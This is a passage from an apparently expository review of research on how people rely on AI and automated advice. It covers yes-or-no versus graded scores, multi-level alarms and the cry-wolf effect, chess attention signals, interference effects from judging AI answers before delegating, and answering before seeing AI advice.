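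It isn't clear why coarsening helped the loan specialists and not the fact-checkers. One possible reason is that the fact-checkers had information of their own. Another is that Agarwal and colleagues deliberately avoided words such as "likely true" and gave each level as a probability (24%, 57% or 81%). If the word "yes" caused much of the benefit in the loan experiment, a signal without it should help less. The studies also differed in the number of levels and in the participants' expertise. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, in their setting, a yes-or-no signal would be best for making people follow the AI, but the exact score is best for accuracy.

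People's own information may matter less as AI systems improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. More tasks would then resemble the loan experiment, but this weakens the case for giving anyone a signal. In that experiment, a computer that approved every applicant above 50% would have been right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for specialists who had the yes-or-no signal. Replacing the exact score with a yes-or-no signal is useful there only if a person must make the final decision, for instance because the lender is legally liable for it.

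Hiding the score may also prevent people from learning. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells were cancerous, before and after practising with an AI that was right 94% of the time. Their first estimates were far too close to 0% or 100%. Calibration, or how closely their stated chances matched how often they were right, didn't improve among those who saw only the AI's categories. Nor did it improve among those who saw accurate, and therefore nearly certain, probabilities. Those who saw probabilities less certain than the AI's accuracy justified reduced their calibration error by about a third. Exact scores therefore seem able to teach people to be less overconfident only if the scores are cautious enough.

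### Admissions officers and two equally good scores

A near-tie is harder to judge when the score is uncertain, because another model of similar quality might put the same person on the other side of the cut-off. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied how experts respond to this uncertainty. They built two models to predict admission to a selective American university, using slightly different years of past applications. The models were about equally accurate but gave 73.2% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

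During the 2021–22 admissions cycle, officers saw one score from a randomly chosen model beside each of 19,545 applications. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), an effect not distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little effect on decisions, and that their data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of one percentage point would still raise a typical applicant's chances by about a quarter.

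Larger disagreements between the models did not have steadily larger effects. When the first model's score was three points higher than the second's, officers admitted 5.3% of applicants if they saw the higher score and 1.6% if they saw the lower one. (The paper reports this difference as negative, but by its own definition it is positive.) When the second model's score was five points higher, officers admitted no applicants if they saw the higher score and 4.7% if they saw the lower one. These groups are small, so the results may be mostly noise.

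Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak average effect. Officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them but sensibly ignored small differences. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. It also can't show whether officers under-relied on the scores, because there is no agreed correct answer about whom a university should admit.

Each score in the experiment covered a tenth of the range of applicants, so the experiment didn't compare exact scores with categories. But the university used no cut-off and told officers to treat the score as a rough guide, whereas in Kentucky a single point could change both the label and the recommendation. Officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read. If the university had replaced the scores with a yes-or-no signal, some applicants would have received a "yes" from one model and a "no"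 from the other. An officer who saw only one answer could not have known that the case was so close.

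## Alarms with two, three or four levels

A yes-or-no signal can make a loan applicant with a score of 51% look the same as one with 95%. A designer who wants to keep the signal simple could add a level or two, such as "probably yes", instead of showing the exact score. Much of the research on how people use such levels comes from studies of alarms in settings such as cockpits, chemical plants and security checkpoints. A basic alarm has two levels, sounding and silent.

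### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

In 2001 Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not acting while it is silent. A nurse who runs to every alarm but keeps checking the quiet monitors shows high compliance and low reliance. Over-reliance in the general sense can therefore mean either acting on a false alarm or overlooking a danger because no alarm sounded.

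Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, define the positive predictive value as the share of alarms that are true, and the negative predictive value as the share of silences in which nothing is wrong. How far a person complies with alarms should depend on the positive predictive value, and how far they rely on silence should depend on the negative predictive value.

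People don't keep compliance and reliance fully separate. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) varied how often alarms were true and how often silences could be trusted, then measured how quickly people responded and how much evidence they demanded before acting. Compliance with alarms did not depend on how trustworthy the silences were, but reliance on silences did depend on how often the alarms were true. False alarms can therefore make people trust the system less when it is silent, as well as when it sounds an alarm.

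### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Signal detection theory explains where false alarms come from. An alarm system measures something that tends to be higher in dangerous cases than in harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. The designer chooses a threshold, and the alarm sounds for everything above it. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate (the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that set it off).

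A separate number, d′ ("d-prime"), describes how well the system tells the two kinds of case apart, wherever the threshold is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated a system that looks for knives, guns and other forbidden items in subway passengers' bags. Its most accurate version flagged 27 of 30 bags that contained such an item (90%) and 7 of 70 that didn't (10%), so d′ is 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56.

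In the simulation, 27 of the 34 alarms (79%) were true. But forbidden items are far rarer in real stations than in Zhou's 100 images. Suppose 1 bag in 100 contains a forbidden item, and 10,000 bags go through the same machine. The second row of the table shows what happens if the designer raises the threshold until only 1% of harmless bags set off the alarm, with d′ still at 2.56.

| Threshold | Dangerous bags flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
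|---|---|---|---|
| As in the simulation | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 8% |
| Higher | 59 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 37% |

The system is as good as before, but with the original threshold a screener now gets 11 false alarms for every true one. Harmless bags are so much more common that a small share of them outnumbers nearly all the dangerous ones. Raising the threshold helps, but most alarms are still false, and the machine misses 41 dangerous bags instead of 10. With the original threshold, 99.9% of the bags that don't set off the alarm are harmless.

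After many false alarms, people respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Getty and others in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

Ignoring alarms is sometimes the right choice. Consider a screener who gets 11 false alarms for every true one and has no information besides the alarm. The screener should search every flagged bag if missing a weapon is more than 11 times as bad as an unnecessary search, and otherwise search none. Many people instead answer alarms about as often as alarms are true, which psychologists call probability matching. If 80% of alarms are true, they answer about 80% of them. When both kinds of error are equally bad, someone who does this is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, whereas someone who answers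 every alarm is right 80% of the time.

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants. In the first, participants couldn't check whether an alarm was true. When half the alarms were true, 8% of participants answered nearly every alarm, compared with 90% when nine in ten were true. When half or fewer were true, most participants left a significant number unanswered.

### Adding "potentially" and "probably"

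In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm, whose extra levels show how likely an alert is to be true. A designer usually keeps the low threshold of an ordinary alarm and divides the alerts above it, for example into yellow warnings and red alarms. The number of alerts stays the same, but people can tell the doubtful ones from the rest.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared alarms with two, three and four levels in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014). In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students calculated orders for supplies while containers of the finished product went past. A light and a message reported whether each container's molecular weight was "ok", "potentially too high", "probably too high" or "too high". Students had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other information about it. They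 lost two points for each unnecessary repair or unrepaired fault.

Each student used one system. All three systems had a d′ of 1.7 and gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, of which 30 were faulty. Before the main task, students practised on 100 containers and learned how often each kind of alert was true.

| System | Alert | Share that were true | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
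| Three levels | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Four levels | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |
| Four levels | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Four levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |

Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four. Since the alert was the only information they had, the response rates imply about 35 wrong decisions with two levels, 22 with three and 18 with four. The improvement came mainly from fewer unnecessary repairs. Neither missed faults nor performance on the orders differed significantly.

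The students with two levels showed the cry-wolf effect, but by the experiment's scoring they still answered too many alarms. With equal penalties, an alarm is worth answering only if it is more likely true than false. Ignoring all 68 red alarms would have led to 29 mistakes, fewer than the students made. Students with more levels answered fewer of the doubtful alarms and more of the reliable ones, because they could answer every red alarm without answering the rest.

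The last three rows of the table suggest that students didn't use all four levels. They treated yellow like green and amber much like red. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspected that the benefit of the four-level system came from its middle threshold, between yellow and amber, and that an alarm with only that threshold might do as well.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this on 60 students in nearly the same simulation. They added a fourth system, a two-level alarm that sounded only when the four-level system would have shown amber or red. About 69% of its alarms were true.

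This stricter alarm performed better than all the others. Its users missed the fewest faults, even though it gave no alarm for about 7 of the 30 faulty containers, compared with about 1 for the ordinary two-level alarm. They made up for this by responding to the alarms it did give. These users all made exactly the same number of each kind of error, as one would expect if everybody simply followed the system.

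Of the 14 students whose alarm had four levels, 10 ignored nearly all the yellow warnings, and half responded to nearly all the amber ones. As a group, the 14 told faulty containers from good ones better than students with the ordinary alarm did. This time, three levels were not significantly better than two, and four were not significantly better than three. With about 15 students per system, the experiment could easily have missed modest differences, but it does confirm that many people treat four levels as two.

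Merging was also sensible. Students could only repair a container or leave it, so even a perfect decision-maker would have sorted the alerts into two groups. By the figures in the table, such a person would have made about 17 mistakes with three levels, four levels or the stricter alarm. Students came closer to that number with some systems than with others. Most yellow warnings in the three-level system were false, but students still answered about a quarter of them. The stricter alarm had no comparable warning to make them hesitate.

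However, this result depends on missed faults and unnecessary repairs carrying equal penalties. If missing a fault were nine times as bad as an unnecessary repair, people should respond to every alert with more than a 10% chance of being true, including the yellow ones at 18%. Someone who treated yellow as green would then wrongly ignore about 6 of the 30 faults, and nobody using the stricter alarm would be alerted to those faults. As with the loan officers' cut-off, the stricter threshold works if it is close to the point where people should act.

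Zirk and colleagues doubt that many companies would install the stricter alarm, because designers could face blame for a danger their system failed to report. They recommend four levels as a compromise. They see medicine as a possible exception because a patient's condition often develops gradually, so a stricter alarm might only sound later rather than miss the problem.

### Pilots who gained nothing from a third level

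*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found no benefit from a third alert level. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, a stand-in for flying the aircraft. A display in the corner of the screen showed nearby traffic, and an alert warned of aircraft that would come too close. In the three-level version, borderline aircraft, which would pass 3 or 4 miles away, triggered a milder alert: an amber border or the spoken words "traffic traffic".

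The pilots detected conflicts no better with three levels than with two. In the first experiment they also steered slightly worse, with an average error of 282 compared with 265. In the second, where false alarms were more common, the third level made them less accurate at detecting conflicts when the steering was difficult.

The third level may have helped so little because it did not make the strongest alerts more reliable. In the second experiment, 42 of the 58 two-level alerts were true (72%), as were 30 of the 42 strongest alerts in the three-level version (71%). In the chemical plant, by contrast, the share of red alarms that were true rose from 43% to 88% when the designers added yellow. Most of the pilots' two-level alerts were also true already, because about half of all the aircraft were real conflicts, so there was little cry-wolf effect for a third level to reduce.

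Wickens and Colcombe's results also seem to contradict the case for stricter alarms. The alarm produced equal numbers of false alarms and misses in the first experiment, and four false alarms for every miss in the second. Pilots in the second experiment were much better at detecting conflicts, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89, and they steered better. The better steering fits Meyer's account of reliance, because pilots who can trust that a silent alarm means no conflict don't have to keep looking at the traffic. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the better detection, though they suggest that slower responses gave pilots longer to see how each conflict developed. Unlike the students in the plant, pilots could look at the traffic for themselves, so a false alarm led to a glance instead of a wrong decision. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the advantage might disappear where conflicts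 are rare and most alarms are false.

### Four messages at a subway checkpoint

Zhou's X-ray experiment also let people inspect each case for themselves. The system was right 70% of the time for six of the 18 graduate students who took part, 80% for another six and 90% for the other six. Each student judged 100 images with each of three kinds of advice, and had nine seconds per image.

The binary alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe". The likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images that the system classified with less certainty. The third format, which Zhou calls an automated decision, hid from students every image that the system classified as safe.

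With the binary alarm, students became better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones as the system improved. In d′, a measure of this ability, they beat the system alone by about 70% at the lowest reliability, 41% at the middle one and 11% at the highest. With four messages, they did worst at the highest reliability. Their d′ was 1.87, below the 2.56 they could have reached by following the system and significantly below their d′ with the binary alarm. At the two lower reliabilities, 70% and 80%, the number of messages made no significant difference.

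Zhou suggests that the extra messages confused people when the system was already accurate enough to follow. The thresholds people should use may help explain this. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes how researchers measure compliance and reliance by how far an alarm or a silence shifts how much evidence a person demands.

With the 90% system, "Danger" meant that the odds of the bag containing a forbidden item were about 4 to 1. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a screener should clear such a bag only when the evidence from the image against a forbidden item is stronger than 4 to 1. "Safe" meant odds of 1 to 21. With four messages, the odds of a forbidden item were 8 to 1 for "Danger", 3 to 4 for "Warning", 2 to 7 for "Possible safe" and 1 to 56 for "Safe". Screeners had to remember four standards of evidence instead of two,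 although only 16 of the 100 images carried "Warning" or "Possible safe".

Students could have recovered the binary alarm by merging the four messages into two, so those who did worse with four evidently didn't do this consistently. The new messages may have led them to override a good system too often. This is a guess, because the experiment had only six people at each reliability and Zhou doesn't break down the errors by message.

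Zhou recommends likelihood alarms for less reliable systems and binary alarms or automated decisions for very reliable ones. The detection results support only the advice to prefer two messages over four at 90% reliability. The evidence for likelihood alarms at 70% comes from interviews and trust ratings, and the trust ratings did not differ significantly between formats. Students in the 70% condition wanted more information and felt they had to check every "safe" image, which is low reliance in Meyer's sense.

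The evidence for automated decisions is weaker still, because Zhou compared them with the other formats only on trust. Students using the 90% system gave them the highest trust ratings, but no student saw the images that the system judged "safe", so none could override those judgements. The 90% system would still have let through 3 of the 30 dangerous bags, and the 70% system 9.

### When people can look more closely

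A middle level may be more useful if people can respond to it by looking more closely, instead of only acting on it or ignoring it. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, participants could check whether an alarm was true, and the cry-wolf effect became much smaller. The effect also shrank when checking took more effort, but an additional task affected the result.

In an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, participants could also check an alarm before acting on it. Those with a two-level alarm checked 92% of its alarms. Those with three levels checked 92% of the amber warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, and acted on the other red ones at once. Both groups made about equally few mistakes, but the three-level group had more time for its orders and completed more of them, so people had a reason to treat amber and red differently.

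Poulidis, Ge and colleagues distinguish attention signals, which only indicate that a closer look is needed, from action signals, which indicate what to do. In *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), they studied about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. At critical moments in some games, an AI system showed players the best move. In other games it only marked the same moments as important, and in the rest it gave no help.

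Both signals improved play. Action signals, which showed players the answer, led to better moves at the critical moments, but afterwards, without guidance, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Attention signals helped less at the critical moments, but players also did better in the moves that followed. For experts, an attention signal gave more than 70% of the benefit of an action signal, while novices often needed the answer.

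Poulidis and colleagues call the decline after action signals the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to reduced effort. One player quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* admitted to getting lazy and trusting the moves without calculating. But the best move may also have led players into positions they didn't understand. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) points out that recommending a strong chess program's move assumes the player will continue perfectly. If the AI can help only once, it should suggest the move after which that player is likely to do best. Under either explanation, a player who accepted the best move was not over-relying on the AI at that moment, because the advice was correct.

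An extra level is therefore most likely to help when it separates alerts that call for different responses, and when people have the time and information to respond differently. A "possible" alert is useful to a doctor who can order another test. A doctor who can only treat or not treat will probably respond to it as they would to "probable" or "all clear". Responding as if it were "all clear" is more dangerous when missed illnesses are much worse than unnecessary treatment.

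## Judging the AI's answer before deciding whether to delegate

A doctor who sees a "possible" alert may have to record whether they agree with it before they choose a treatment. Recording an answer puts the case in a category, and doing so may change which treatment they choose. Psychologists have studied this by asking people to sort some cases into categories before acting on them, and to act on other cases straight away. If sorting itself has no effect, people should choose each action at the same rate whether or not they sort first.

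### Sorting faces before acting on them

In 2000 Townsend and colleagues showed participants photographs of faces. On some trials, participants said whether the face belonged to a "good guy" or a "bad guy" and then chose to attack or withdraw. On others, they only chose an action. *Interference effects of categorization on decision making* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2016) describes this experiment and reports three new ones with 721 students.

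One type of face belonged to a bad guy 60% of the time, and the other type 40% of the time. Attacking a bad guy earned a reward 70% of the time, and attacking a good guy 30% of the time. For the first type, attacking therefore earned a reward in 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54% of cases, and withdrawing in 46%. The best policy was to attack every face of the first type and withdraw from every face of the second. Participants' own labels should have made no difference, because they were guesses based on the same face.

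To compare the two kinds of trial, psychologists use the law of total probability, which adds up the different ways an event can happen:

chance of attacking = chance of saying "good" × chance of attacking after "good" + chance of saying "bad" × chance of attacking after "bad"

On trials where people gave a label, the total always matches the attack rate, because every attack followed one label or the other. The test is whether the same total also predicts how often people attack when nobody asks for a label. It should if people silently sort the face anyway and then act as they would have after saying the label aloud. Psychologists call a mismatch a violation of the law of total probability, or an interference effect. The arithmetic is still sound in such cases, but the assumption that asking for a label changes nothing has failed.

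The most striking mismatch came from a 2009 experiment by Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky with 26 participants. For faces that usually belonged to bad guys, the total was:

0.19 × 43% + 0.81 × 64% = 60%

When participants didn't have to give a label, they attacked 69% of these faces, which is more than after either label (43% and 64%). They therefore can't simply have sorted the faces silently and then acted as they did on the other trials, because that would have produced a rate between 43% and 64%.

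Wang and Busemeyer's larger experiments found a much smaller mismatch of the same kind. Across the 455 participants in the first two experiments, people attacked faces that usually belonged to bad guys 3.5 percentage points less often when they had to label them first (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.3). For faces that usually belonged to good guys, the average difference was 0.8 points and could have been chance. In the third experiment, the gap was about 3 points when the right action earned a reward 60% of the time, and it disappeared when the rate was 80%. Labelling seems to matter most when people are unsure what to do.

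Even where the effect was real, it barely lowered participants' chance of a reward. Attacking these faces was rewarded 8 percentage points more often than withdrawing, so 3.5 points fewer attacks lowered the chance of a reward by about 0.3 points. However, the effect may be larger in some individuals than it is on average. Townsend and colleagues found statistically significant violations in 25% of their 138 participants, when chance alone would normally produce about 5%.

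In the second and third experiments, Wang and Busemeyer also included trials on which the computer labeled the face. In the second, participants attacked 69% of the usually bad faces when the computer labeled them "bad", compared with 61% when participants chose that label themselves. The higher rate was reasonable because the computer's label was always correct and raised the chance that an attack would succeed from 54% to 70%. Participants' own labels were guesses, yet after choosing "good" they attacked 37% of the same type of face. They may have treated a guess as settled, as people often do when they reason from an uncertain category. Or a particular face may have looked friendlier to them, which would explain both the label and the decision to withdraw.

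### Agreeing with an AI before delegating to it

Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, made the same comparison with AI advice. They had 192 participants, 149 from the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and 43 from a graduate school for military officers, act as image analysts. Each participant saw 21 pictures in which an AI system had supposedly identified and counted objects. Some pictures were unclear, and in others the AI's markings overlapped and hid details.

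The AI was simulated, and its answers were right 48% of the time. Humr and Canan didn't tell participants this, and said the answers came from several systems so that participants wouldn't learn how reliable any one of them was.

Humr and Canan randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group had to agree or disagree with the AI's answer for each picture, while the other only acknowledged having seen it. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to delegate the decision to AI in the future, and Humr and Canan counted a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate. They also varied how long participants had to spend on the rating, from 5 to 35 seconds.

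At 5 seconds, the first group agreed with the AI 70.97% of the time. They chose to delegate in 59.66% of the cases where they had agreed and 13.89% of those where they had disagreed. The total chance of delegating was therefore:

0.7097 × 0.5966 + 0.2903 × 0.1389 = 0.4637

In the group that never had to agree or disagree with the AI's answer, the chance of delegating was 0.4118, which was 5.2 percentage points lower than in the group that judged the answer first. The table gives all seven timings, with differences calculated before rounding.

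| Time for the rating | Agreed with the AI | Delegated after judging | Delegated without judging | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 71.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% | 5.2 |
| 10 seconds | 85.0% | 63.4% | 61.0% | 2.5 |
| 15 seconds | 62.3% | 46.5% | 45.6% | 1.0 |
| 20 seconds | 68.3% | 48.8% | 49.3% | −0.5 |
| 25 seconds | 85.7% | 66.0% | 61.8% | 4.2 |
| 30 seconds | 83.3% | 62.1% | 59.4% | 2.7 |
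| 35 seconds | 79.1% | 55.8% | 52.6% | 3.2 |

The differences in delegation between the groups average 2.6 points and don't rise or fall steadily with time. At 20 seconds, the group that judged first delegated slightly less. Whether people agreed with the AI's answer affected delegation far more than whether they had to state their judgment. At 5 seconds, those who agreed were 46 points more likely to delegate than those who disagreed.

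### Whether the difference could be chance

Humr and Canan describe "clear violations of total probability", but they report no significance test for the differences in the table. They write in the abstract that violations occurred at all seven timings, but in the results section that they occurred at most of them. An anonymous reviewer of the paper called the interference effects "negligible" and objected to using Mechanical Turk participants.

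A rough calculation supports the reviewer. Suppose each group had 96 people and everyone rated three pictures at each timing, which makes 288 ratings per group at each timing. If the ratings were independent, the 5.2-point gap at 5 seconds would have a standard error of about 4.1 points, so it could easily be chance. The average gap of 2.6 points would have a standard error of about 1.6. The real uncertainty is greater because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

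Six of the seven differences are in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because each group's ratings came from the same people at every timing. If the first group happened to include a few more people who like AI, its figures would be higher in every row. The face experiments avoided this problem by comparing each person's choices with and without a label.

The cut-off of 75 for delegation is another weakness. Humr and Canan chose it partly because earlier studies had found that people trust a machine only when it performs correctly 70% to 80% of the time. But a machine's accuracy isn't the same as a person's rating of how likely they are to delegate. Moving from 74 to 76 counts as a changed decision, while moving from 10 to 70 does not. Humr and Canan say that cut-offs of 50 or 60 produced larger violations, so they didn't pick 75 to exaggerate the effect, but they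 don't report those figures.

Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that judging an AI's answer makes people more likely to accept a recommendation. Delegating meant that AI would catalogue the image for faster future processing, and the experiment never returned to that choice. No participant overrode a live decision, and delegating unwisely had no bad consequences for participants. The choice to agree or disagree with the AI's answer was the closest thing to accepting or overriding advice, but only one group made it, so there is no comparison group.

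That choice does show a sign of over-reliance. Participants agreed with the AI about 76% of the time on average, but it was right only 48% of the time. Even if they agreed with every correct answer, they must also have agreed with more than half of the wrong ones. The experiment can't show whether they would have done better alone, because nobody examined the pictures without the AI's markings.

### How a quantum model produces the difference

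Humr and Canan explain their results with quantum probability, a set of mathematical rules from physics. Humr, Canan and Demir (2025), in *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human-AI Decision-Making*, stress that using these rules doesn't imply the brain is a quantum system. The rules appeal to some psychologists because they allow one question to change the answer to the next. Humr and colleagues cite a 1997 Gallup poll that asked 1,002 people whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Reversing the order of the two questions made a difference of 15 percentage points.

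Ordinary probability models assume that a person who hasn't answered yet already agrees or disagrees with the AI, even if nobody else knows which. In a quantum model, the person is in neither state until they answer. They can reach the decision to delegate through agreement or disagreement, and the model gives each route an amplitude, a number whose squared size is a probability.

When the person has to answer the first question, the model squares the two amplitudes separately and adds the results, which gives the usual total. When they don't, it adds the amplitudes first and squares the sum. That creates an extra term:

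chance of delegating = usual total + 2 × first amplitude × second amplitude × cos θ

The angle θ describes how the two routes combine, and its cosine ranges from −1 to 1. A positive cosine makes the probability of delegation higher than the usual total, a negative cosine makes it lower, and a cosine of zero leaves it unchanged.

At 5 seconds, the route through agreement had a probability of 0.423 and the route through disagreement 0.040. Their square roots, 0.65 and 0.20, are the sizes of the amplitudes. The extra term is therefore 0.26 × cos θ. To get from the usual total of 0.464 to the observed 0.412, cos θ has to be about −0.2:

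0.464 + 0.26 × (−0.2) = 0.412

If θ can take any value, however, the formula can produce any delegation rate from about 20% to 72%, so choosing θ to match 41% after seeing the data does not support the model. The model is testable only if something else determines θ, such as the same person's behaviour in another condition.

The simplest quantum model also fails here because it requires the chance of delegating after agreement and the chance after disagreement to add up to 100%. At 5 seconds, they add up to 74%. Humr and Canan therefore turned to larger models. The one they fitted mixes quantum and ordinary probability and has five adjustable numbers, which they chose to match the average ratings they had already collected. They don't report how well an ordinary model would have done.

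Wang and Busemeyer tested their quantum model more strictly by using it to describe several conditions at once. For the usually bad faces, it gave gaps of 2, 3 and 2 points when the right action paid off 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. The observed gaps were 3, 4 and 0. The model correctly gave no gap for the other faces, but it did not reproduce the lack of a gap for the usually bad faces at 80%.

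Quantum models have also done well in other studies of changing judgements. In *A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human-AI Interactions*, Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2023) found that a quantum model predicted people's changing ratings of an AI system's reliability better than an ordinary model. They suggest that it may simply have handled highly variable ratings better. In *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* (2025), a quantum model described people's choices between gambles better than two rivals. Neither result bears directly on whether agreeing with an AI changes what people do next.

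Some later descriptions overstate the evidence. Humr and colleagues write that participants in the face experiments "reversed their behaviors" when they didn't have to categorise first. In the larger experiments, the change was about 3.5 points for one type of face, and the average participant attacked most of those faces in both conditions.

### Explanations without quantum probability

The usual alternative is a Markov model, in which a person is always in one definite state and moves between states with fixed probabilities. In this model, someone looking at a face already thinks "good" or "bad", and asking them only reveals which, so the model predicts no difference between people who answer the question and people who don't.

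*Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* (2019) shows how general this prediction is, using an experiment by Kvam and colleagues. Participants watched moving dots and later rated how confident they were about the direction. On some trials they first chose left or right, while on others they pressed a key the researchers had specified. Every Markov model predicts the same overall ratings in both cases, as long as only the dots influence what people think after the first response. Kvam and colleagues found that the ratings differed.

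This result counts against the idea that a choice only reveals a belief, but explaining it doesn't require quantum probability. A Markov model can produce the same result if answering the first question changes the probabilities of what the person does next. Humr and Canan object that such a model could no longer be tested, since it could fit any result. That is true if the probabilities may change in any way, but a psychological theory that predicts the direction of the change can be tested.

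Commitment is one such theory. People who say they agree with the AI may become more willing to delegate because they want to act consistently, while those who say they disagree may become less willing. If agreeing raised delegation by 12 points and disagreeing lowered it by 12, the overall effect at 5 seconds, when 71% agreed and 29% disagreed, would be (0.71 − 0.29) × 12, or about 5 points, which is almost exactly the difference that Humr and Canan found.

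If commitment is the cause, the difference should be larger when more people agree with the AI. The two smallest differences in the table, at 15 and 20 seconds, did occur at the two lowest rates of agreement, but with seven such uncertain figures this is only a hint. Researchers could test the explanation by varying how often the AI is right, so that people sometimes disagree with most of its answers. If commitment is the cause, judging first should make delegation less likely in those cases.

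Commitment explains the face experiments less well. Participants called about four-fifths of the usually bad faces "bad", so staying consistent with their labels should have made them attack more often after labelling, but they attacked less often.

Confidence may also carry over from one decision to the next. In *Confidence Is the Bridge between Multi-stage Decisions* (2016), people were faster and less accurate in their second decision after an error in their first, even though nobody had told them about the error. The paper's explanation is that they sensed how likely they were to have been right and adjusted their approach to the second decision. Lapses of attention that affect both decisions could produce a similar pattern. If confidence does carry over, someone who agrees with an AI's answer after a careful look may feel more confident about delegating than someone who only clicks to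 continue.

Having to agree or disagree may simply make people look at the picture for longer. It would be fairer to ask the second group an unrelated question about the picture, so that both groups had to examine it. Wang and Busemeyer considered a similar explanation for the results with faces and rejected it, because closer attention should have led people to classify more of the usually bad faces correctly and therefore to attack more of them.

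Another possibility, which signal detection models assume, is that sorting and acting both depend on the face, but in different ways. In the simplest version, asking for a label doesn't affect the action. Wang and Busemeyer also considered a version in which labelling makes people more reluctant to attack in general, but this reluctance should reduce attacks on both types of face, and only one type showed the effect.

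Their data show that the label doesn't fully determine the decision. After calling a face "bad", participants attacked 61% of the usually bad faces but 53% of the usually good ones, so they were still responding to the face itself. A good theory has to explain how the face and the label combine. Zheng, Busemeyer and Nosofsky (2023) address this problem in *Integrating Categorization and Decision-Making*, noting that researchers had usually studied categorising and deciding separately. An integrated account can let what a person sees affect what they do directly, as well as through the label.

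### Answering before seeing the advice

Humr and Canan's participants saw the AI's answer before they judged it, so the AI may already have influenced what they saw in the picture. People who classify the case before seeing any advice have their own opinion to compare with the AI's. That may protect them from wrong advice, but they may also be reluctant to change their opinion.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an early experiment with 199 people that included this procedure. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. Some saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

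Together, the last three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. This result combines all three designs, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from answering first.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested the procedure more directly. Its 86 participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, the AI's answer appeared with the photographs. In another, participants answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their answer. The table shows each result as a share of all decisions.

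| Result | Advice shown with the photographs | Advice shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Rejected correct advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its answer | – | 1.9% |
| Correct final decision | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Answering first reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance by this count, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Part of the reason is the cases in the third row, where a participant's first answer matched the AI's wrong one, so no advice appeared and the participant had no reason to reconsider. With these cases added to the first row, 2.8% of decisions matched a wrong AI answer, compared with 2.1% in the other condition.

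The low rate of under-reliance is also slightly misleading, because participants usually agreed with the AI and so rarely saw its advice. When the AI contradicted them, they changed their answer 44% of the time. The published percentages imply they switched about 59% of the time when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but still rejected about two in five correct answers that could have fixed a mistake.

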